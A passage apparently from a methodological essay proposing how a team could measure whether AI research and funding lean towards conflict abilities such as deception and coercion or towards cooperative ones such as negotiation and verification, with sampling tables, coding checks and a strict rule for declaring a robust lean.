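A team could address several of these problems with existing methods. Before drawing any sample, it would publish its codebook, definitions and rule for declaring a winner, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the result.

| Part of the study | What the team would do |
|---|---|
| Papers | Sample 6,000 a year from general AI, multi-agent and security conferences, and from preprints |
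| Grants | Sample 1,500 a year from civilian, military and philanthropic funders, and record the amounts |
| Coding | Have two people label each item independently and a third settle disagreements, then publish all the labels |
| Definitions | Calculate every result by topic, stated purpose, payer or user, and expected effect |
| Abilities | Give separate results for negotiation, verification, commitment, attack, coercion, deception and exploitation |
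| Models | Run the same tests on each year's leading models, with and without an adjustment for general capability |

If each label took ten minutes, the coding would take 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. A funder with a few million dollars to allocate could afford that. A language model could suggest which items to sample, but people would assign the labels used in the measures.

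Reporting each ability separately makes sampling harder. If only 50 of 100,000 papers were about verification, a random sample of 6,000 would include about three, so coders would again have to read a larger fraction of the papers likely to be on that topic. Some cells of the final table would still have no result. With no published test of how well models verify agreements, for example, the team should write "no test" rather than zero.

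Each year, the team would repeat the study with the same codebook. It would also mix a few hundred items from the first year into the new sample without telling the coders. If coders labelled these items differently the second time, some of the apparent trend would come from changes in the coding rather than in the research. If the team changed the codebook, it would use both versions for one year. To detect relabelling, the team would compare each new summary of a continuing grant with the code, datasets and patents that the project produced.

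### What would count as a robust lean?

If all the ratios are on the same side of 1, the index has the same sign whatever the weights. A strict rule for identifying a robust lean therefore doesn't need weights.

| Condition | Robust lean towards conflict | Robust lean towards cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, money and model performance, under every definition that applies | Every ratio above 1, with its whole 95% confidence interval above 1 | Every ratio below 1, with its whole 95% confidence interval below 1 |
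| Allowance for hidden work | Ratios for papers and money above 2 | Ratios for papers and money below 0.5 |
| Repetition | Same result three years running | Same result three years running |

The limits of 2 and 0.5 allow for a quarter of all work being hidden and entirely on the side opposite the measured lean. A quarter is close to the classified share of ordinary American defence research. When the measured lean is towards conflict, this allowance is probably too generous, because it assumes that all secret work is about cooperation. The team could therefore also report the result under a milder assumption.

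Agreement among three measures in a single year could be chance. If each pointed either way at random, all three would agree a quarter of the time. Three years of agreement would be much stronger evidence, but not as strong as nine independent measurements, because a flaw in the codebook would recur every year. The team should also apply the rule separately to the total amount of work and to its growth, because the two can point in opposite directions.

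The invented field fails the rule because money points one way while papers and model performance point the other. The team would report no robust lean and publish the table. Real portfolios could easily fail for years, and a critic could reasonably complain that such a strict rule lets a ministry or company dismiss every warning as inconclusive. Reporting results for pairs of abilities would partly address this problem. Even if the overall balance were uncertain, research on deception could be clearly ahead of research on verification in both papers and money, and a funder could act on that result.
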